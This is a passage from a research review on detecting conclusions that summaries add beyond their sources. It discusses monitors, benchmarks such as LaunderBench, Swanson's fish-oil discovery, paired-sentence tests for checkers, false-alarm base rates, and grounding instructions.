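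The researchers tested the monitor with four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using posts arranged in the same way for both. When the monitor raised an alarm, the model received a warning that no post established the claim. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers substituted fictional names and generated new posts.

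These gains are less impressive than they look. The researchers introduced the answer "uncertain" along with the monitor and counted it as correct for a rumour, so the warning may not account for all of the improvement. Two-thirds of the claims were rumours, so a model that never accepted a claim would have been right 66.4% of the time. With fictional names, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, only about 2 to 10 points above that, and each did worse with real names.

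The monitor also missed support for many true claims. It found a grounding post for 38.8% of true claims, compared with 6.3% of rumours. Some of the other true claims may have needed several posts together, which the monitor doesn't allow. Hu and colleagues suggest that an extended version could identify each premise of a conclusion, link it to a source and check the steps between them.

The monitor's requirement for a single post resembles Wikipedia's requirement that a source directly support a statement. It is stricter about routine calculations, which Wikipedia allows, because a checker couldn't add figures from two posts.

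### Valid conclusions that no source states

The monitor would flag the ratio in Version 4 just as it would flag the causal claim in Version 3. It labels a post as suggestive if the post establishes a claim only in combination with others, and neither post gives accidents per inspector. The flag would correctly indicate that neither post contains the ratio, but it wouldn't show that the ratio follows from the figures.

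Many other checkers have the opposite weakness. The citation-checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) allows a judge to combine passages to support a claim but not to infer missing premises. A judge that followed these instructions would reject Version 3 and accept Version 4, which is sensible if the aim is accuracy. The judge must also list the passages it relied on. A list of two might make a reader suspect that neither was enough alone, but the list would look the same if each passage stated the full ratio.

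One of Hu and colleagues' experiments came close to testing whether models notice that a valid conclusion is new. They built artificial worlds from known relations, such as which event came before which, so that a program could determine what the posts established. The posts established some claims directly and others only through several steps. Three small models accepted between 96.3% and 100% of these valid claims. This shows they could recognise valid support in this simple setting, but they didn't have to identify which claims a single post had stated.

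A researcher could make this a test of novelty by adding that question, since the program already distinguishes direct claims from those that need several steps. Ordinary prose would be harder to label because people disagree about when a paraphrase becomes a new conclusion.

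## How to check a summary for added conclusions

Whether an added conclusion is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Readers of an encyclopedia or a news digest expect to learn what others have published, so a ban on added conclusions suits both. But a doctor who asks for a summary of twelve trials of a drug usually wants to know what they show together, which no single trial can show. Some researchers search the literature specifically for conclusions that nobody has drawn.

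### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, drew one such conclusion in 1986. In Raynaud's disease, cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noticed that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Separate research had found that fish oil thins blood and reduces clumping. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had proposed before.

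Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, explain how they look for connections that nobody has published. They start with two bodies of research that fit together logically but don't cite each other, and that other authors have seldom or never cited together. They then search for printed evidence that somebody has already made the connection. A Wikipedia editor who suspects synthesis makes much the same search, but has to delete the conclusion if the search finds nothing, which is the result Swanson and Smalheiser want.

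They wrote that they aimed to draw attention to an association that might be worth investigating, not to "prove" the link they had inferred. Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). But the trial found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and not in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease.

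*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) cited an earlier report of the trial that did not make this distinction. The hypothesis was right about only some of the patients it covered. A 1986 summary stating that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's would have been too broad, even after a successful trial.

A ban on added conclusions can also suppress warnings. There was some evidence that the drug indomethacin protected people against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser combined separate findings and saw that the drug might also worsen patients' thinking. Nobody appeared to have reported this, so they alerted neuroscientists.

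### Pooling reviews and trials

Evidence synthesis needs a different check, because a correct pooled result may appear in none of the sources. Hu and colleagues' monitor looks for a single post that establishes a claim, so it would flag such a result. It is more useful to check whether the conclusion matches the evidence as a whole.

In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024) tested this with critics' film reviews and with medical trials from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of healthcare. For films, they compared the tone of each summary with the share of critics who had liked the film. GPT-4's summaries followed the critics' opinions more closely than the human-written ones did, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.84. For trials, they checked whether a summary reported a significant effect when the statistical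 analysis had found one. GPT-4's summaries matched the analysis 64% of the time and the human-written ones 69%. The human figure may be low partly because of the program that classified the summaries, which the researchers call a weak measure.

The researchers also changed the inputs, a test that anyone judging a pooled summary can copy. Shuffling the documents should make no difference, but it changed the tone of many film summaries and made some models switch between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4 was steadier than most. Removing reviews to make the rest more positive or negative should change the summary's tone, but the models generally changed it too little. When the researchers removed trials so that the pooled result should reverse, GPT-4 matched the new result only 53% of the time. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may do much better.

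### Labelling the inference

A compromise would allow inferences if the summary labels them. The label should state which facts the inference uses and whether it follows from them. Version 4 of the plant summaries could read, "Reported accidents per inspector tripled (calculated from Source 1 and Source 2)." Version 3 needs a more cautious label, such as "Neither source gives a cause. The cuts in inspectors may have contributed to the rise in accidents, but this is our inference."

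This rule keeps conclusions that readers may need and prevents the main harm, which is that readers credit the sources with something they don't contain. It suits research reports and briefings better than an outright ban. Writers may use the label to excuse speculation, but this is manageable if a checker rejects labelled inferences that cite no facts. A more serious problem is that readers may forget the label, because people and machines often pass on a summary's conclusion without its qualifications.

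*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested what happens to such warnings when one model passes its work to another. In each of its 100 scenarios, several web pages repeated a claim about something fictional, and all of them depended on one weak source. When asked directly, GPT-4o classified 97 of the 100 scenarios correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's label to the summary reduced this to 3.

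The experiment suggests that an explicit label survives better than a cautious tone. It concerned weak sources, but the researchers' policy for research agents also requires a model to mark its inferences. *FindLink* (2026) describes a system that assesses connections between scientific findings and keeps an explicit label with each premise. The label shows whether the premise is an observation from a source, an author's claim, something the system derived, or something from the user's question.

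### The procedure

The steps below work under any of these rules, but the rule determines what to do with the claims that remain at the end. The sequence is a proposal, and no published study has tested it as a whole. The last column gives the basis for each step.

| Step | What the checker does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the set of sources and the rule | Normal practice in published tests |
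| 2 | Lists the claims, including causal, temporal and comparative links | Published evidence for splitting texts into claims, but little on links alone |
| 3 | Adds what a reader would infer | Proposal |
| 4 | Tests each claim against every source alone, then against all of them together | Proposal that combines published methods |
| 5 | Exempts paraphrases and routine calculations | Wikipedia's policy, and published evidence that automated checkers wrongly flag them |
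| 6 | Searches for a published source that draws the conclusion | Wikipedia's practice |
| 7 | Sends the rest to human raters and reports their agreement | Published evidence |

The list of sources should give exact versions, since a claim may be new relative to two documents but not to a third. It should also show which documents depend on each other. In the LaunderBench scenarios, seven of the twelve models treated repetitions of one weak source as confirmation in 29% to 96% of cases. A checker who counts five copies of a guess as five sources will make the same mistake. Facts the checker happens to know don't belong on the list. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small study of how models answer from incomplete reference material, counts an added claim as a fault even when it is true.

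**Listing the claims.** *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lists the relations in a sentence before splitting it. It also has the model find the checkable part first and replace pronouns with names. After training, this method produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 from FActScore's prompt, and the final verdicts were more accurate. The improvement can't be credited to the list of relations, because the researchers changed several other things too. Having a person list the claims in a few summaries is a sensible way to see which ones the software missed. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for machine-written expert reports, did this for two reports and obtained 728 claims.

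The checker should pay particular attention to joining words. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) notes that words such as "because" and "however" often mark a relation unambiguously. But "as", "while" and "since" can each have more than one meaning, and the checker should list each plausible meaning as a separate claim. Version 2 would then produce one claim about timing and another about cause.

A simple word search can help find added conclusions. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that flags a summary if it contains a causal phrase, a superlative or a claim of significance that isn't in the source. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.68 at identifying unsupported additions, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.96. The word search costs almost nothing to run, but it can't find a conclusion implied by the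 order of two sentences.

**Adding what readers infer.** To find implied conclusions, the checker can show the summary, with its headings, to a few people who haven't read the sources and ask how they think the facts are connected. If two of them independently say that the cuts caused the accidents, that claim goes on the list. A language model could also act as a reader. Hu and colleagues found that models readily accept rumours that a series of true posts only suggests. This tendency is a weakness in a judge, but it may help in finding implied conclusions.

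**Testing against the sources.** The checker should first look for a passage in one source that states the claim. Two distant passages that together establish it are not enough, even if both are in the same document. If there is no such passage, the checker asks whether all the sources together entail the claim. Removing one source at a time then shows which ones the claim depends on. Version 4, for example, depends on both sources. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, used a similar check to confirm that a conclusion needed both of its premises.

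Checkers that don't exempt routine calculations will flag many harmless sentences. Zhang trained a small model to find errors in quantities, then gave it correct summaries with the units converted, such as 95 °C written as 368.15 K. The model's accuracy on these was 36.5%. Mohammadi found that RAGAS, a standard faithfulness measure, counted arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, along with advice and the statement "I don't have that information". In a small test, RAGAS flagged all 20 answers, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean.

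Mohammadi requires a paraphrase to keep the meaning, so a writer may not change "may" to "will" or "most" to "all". For example, reference material stating that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 does not support the answer "the score needed is 6.5".

The checker can search for a reliable published source that draws the conclusion. If one exists, the conclusion is not synthesis in a Wikipedia article that cites it, but it is still an addition to a summary of particular documents unless the person who ordered the summary agrees to include the new source. The checker should record where they searched, because failing to find a source is only weak evidence that none exists.

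At least two people should judge the remaining claims independently, without seeing the software's verdicts. They should report their agreement before discussing any differences, and report it separately for added conclusions, because agreement can be lower on those. In Mohammadi's blind comparisons between a human rater and an LLM judge, kappa was 0.89 when the only question was, in effect, whether the model had answered or held back. It fell to 0.45 when the rules also covered correct answers that contained an unsupported addition. Clearer rules and newer answers raised it to 0.52, or 0.61 with a stronger judge. Each round covered only 30 parts of answers and had one human rater, who had also written the rules.

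### Testing the checker with paired sentences

Before relying on an automated measure, it is worth finding out whether it can detect an added link at all. A simple test uses pairs of sentences with the same facts and different joining words:

- The plant halved its inspectors, and reported accidents rose by half.
- The plant halved its inspectors, so reported accidents rose by half.

Source 1 and Source 2 support the first sentence but not the causal claim in the second. A measure that gives both sentences the same score fails to detect the added conclusion. FActScore would give them the same score if its splitter dropped the word "so", and SummaC would give both a low score. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) had already suggested that measures which check sentences separately would miss errors in how sentences fit together.

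*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published precedent. Each of its 198 pairs consists of a claim that a passage supports and a slightly stronger one that it doesn't. For instance, a source reports that patients who took a drug had more of some adverse event, and the stronger claim is that the drug caused it. A measure fails if it scores the stronger claim at least as high as the supported one.

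Four LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on 47.2% of the pairs when the prompt asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and on 24.5% when it asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. Listing the ways a claim can be too strong did not change the failure rate further, and with irrelevant criteria in the prompt the judges failed on 50.9%. With the ordinary prompt, they did best on changes such as association to cause, which often show in a single word, and had more trouble with dates, numbers and expressions of doubt. Wang and colleagues excluded claims that draw on several sources, so using the plant sentences would extend their test.

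*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) describes pairs of texts that differ only in the joining word. These pairs tested whether a language model could detect the wrong word, not whether a source supported the link.

The plant test needs two sets of control pairs. In the first set, a source states that the cuts caused the accidents, so the sentence with "so" should no longer lose marks. Without this control, a measure that penalized every use of "so" would pass. In the second set, the change is harmless, such as "and" to "while" where the context rules out a contrast, and the two scores should be almost equal. The results should include the share of pairs in the right order and the average difference in score. With 100 pairs and a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 72% to 88% by chance.

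A measure can rank every pair correctly and still be bad at flagging. Suppose it scores the good and bad sentences 0.91 and 0.90 in one pair, and 0.60 and 0.59 in another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cut-off that rejects the bad sentence in the first pair also rejects the good one in the second. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) found this problem with 889 pairs of news summaries, where a person had deliberately added an error to one summary in each pair. On the main set of pairs, BARTScore gave the worse summary a lower score 91.9% of the time, more often than any other measure tested. Its AUC, which compares summaries across different articles, was only 60.1%. A measure for flagging should therefore pass the paired test and also have a high AUC on unpaired texts. None of the error types in BUMP was a wrong link between two correct facts.

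### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker that performs well in a test can still be wrong most of the time in use, because added conclusions may be rare. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 1,000 claims, of which 40 are added conclusions. A detector catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other claims:

- correct flags: 0.75 × 40 = 30
- false alarms: 0.05 × 960 = 48
- share of flags that are right: 30 ÷ (30 + 48) = 38%

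In the next table, the detector stays the same and only the number of added conclusions changes. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| Added conclusions per 1,000 claims | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 25 | 94% |
| 40 | 30 | 48 | 38% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 49.5 | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | 49.8 | 6% |

The top row resembles a benchmark made of pairs, where half the items are faulty. Even if 94% of a detector's flags were right on such a benchmark, most of its flags would be wrong on the batch with 40 added conclusions.

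Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching every added conclusion does. If the detector caught all 40 added conclusions but still flagged 5% of the other claims, 45% of its flags would be right. If it still caught only 30 but flagged 1% of the other claims, 76% would be right. Even a detector with many false alarms can save work, since people would have to read 78 claims instead of 1,000.

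The 922 claims without a flag would contain the 10 added conclusions that the detector missed. People should therefore check some of these claims too, but a small sample may include none of the 10. With a random sample of 100, this would happen about one time in three, and the checker might wrongly decide that the detector had missed nothing.

The calculation needs a realistic starting estimate of the number of added conclusions, and that estimate varies with the judge. In Mohammadi's study, one judge flagged an unsupported addition in 25% of the parts of one set of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, while another flagged one in 56%. A team can get a better estimate for its own summaries by having people check a random sample before it uses any software.

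### Repairing the summary

Once people have confirmed an added conclusion, the writer can delete it, find a source for it, state the facts separately or label the inference. Deleting it is best when the conclusion could harm someone or the reader doesn't need it. Often the writer only has to delete the link between the facts, which turns Version 3 back into Version 1. If the writer finds a source for the conclusion, the summary should cite that source and not the two that don't state it. A label is worth the extra words when the reader has to make a decision and would want to know about a possible cause. The writer should then check the new wording, since a rewrite can add another link.

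Preventing added conclusions is better than having to find them, and some evidence suggests that a plain instruction helps. Mohammadi gave two models short reference texts that answered only some parts of a three-part question. The texts for incomplete cases were meant to include a tempting inference. One stated that a migrant had paid a health surcharge and that family members had the same entitlement to healthcare, but not what the surcharge paid for. A model could easily conclude that healthcare was free for the whole family. In half the runs, Mohammadi also instructed the models to answer only from the reference text and to say so if it didn't cover something.

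| | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts the material didn't cover: model made an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Parts it did cover: model added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, according to a stronger judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |
| Parts it did cover: model didn't answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

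The instruction almost eliminated claims about parts that the material didn't cover. It didn't make Claude less useful, and it made Llama only slightly less useful, since Llama failed to answer 7% of the parts it could have answered. Most of the remaining faults were answers that overstated the material, and the stronger judge found far more of them. The study is only a pilot with 30 cases, and its models answered questions instead of writing summaries.

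These results seem to conflict with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that asking for accuracy made most models generalise more. The instructions may explain the difference, because a general request to avoid inaccuracies doesn't specify what a model should do when the source lacks the information, while Mohammadi's sentence does. But the tasks and most of the models were also different, so this is only a guess.

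Other safeguards have greater drawbacks. DeYoung and colleagues had GPT-4 write five drafts of each medical summary, chose one that agreed with the majority of the trials, and produced no summary if none agreed. This left 45% of cases without a summary, and the remaining summaries matched the statistical analysis 64% of the time, no more often than before. One weakness is that a majority vote counts every trial equally, while a statistical analysis gives more weight to the more precise ones.

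Caution can also lead a model to understate well-supported claims. In LaunderBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never presented a weakly sourced claim as established, but it also failed to present 21% of the well-sourced claims as established. Claude Haiku 4.5 presented all the well-sourced claims as established and only 2% of the weakly sourced ones, so a model can filter out nearly all weak claims without understating the strong ones.

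None of these studies trained a model to write summaries without added conclusions, but Zhang showed that training can correct a narrow fault in a checker. Extra training on correct summaries with converted units raised the small model's accuracy on such conversions from 36.5% to 98.2%, without making it worse at finding real errors. Someone could similarly train a checker on joining words, using sentence pairs like those about the plant, but they would need control pairs to make sure the checker hadn't just learned to reject the word "so".
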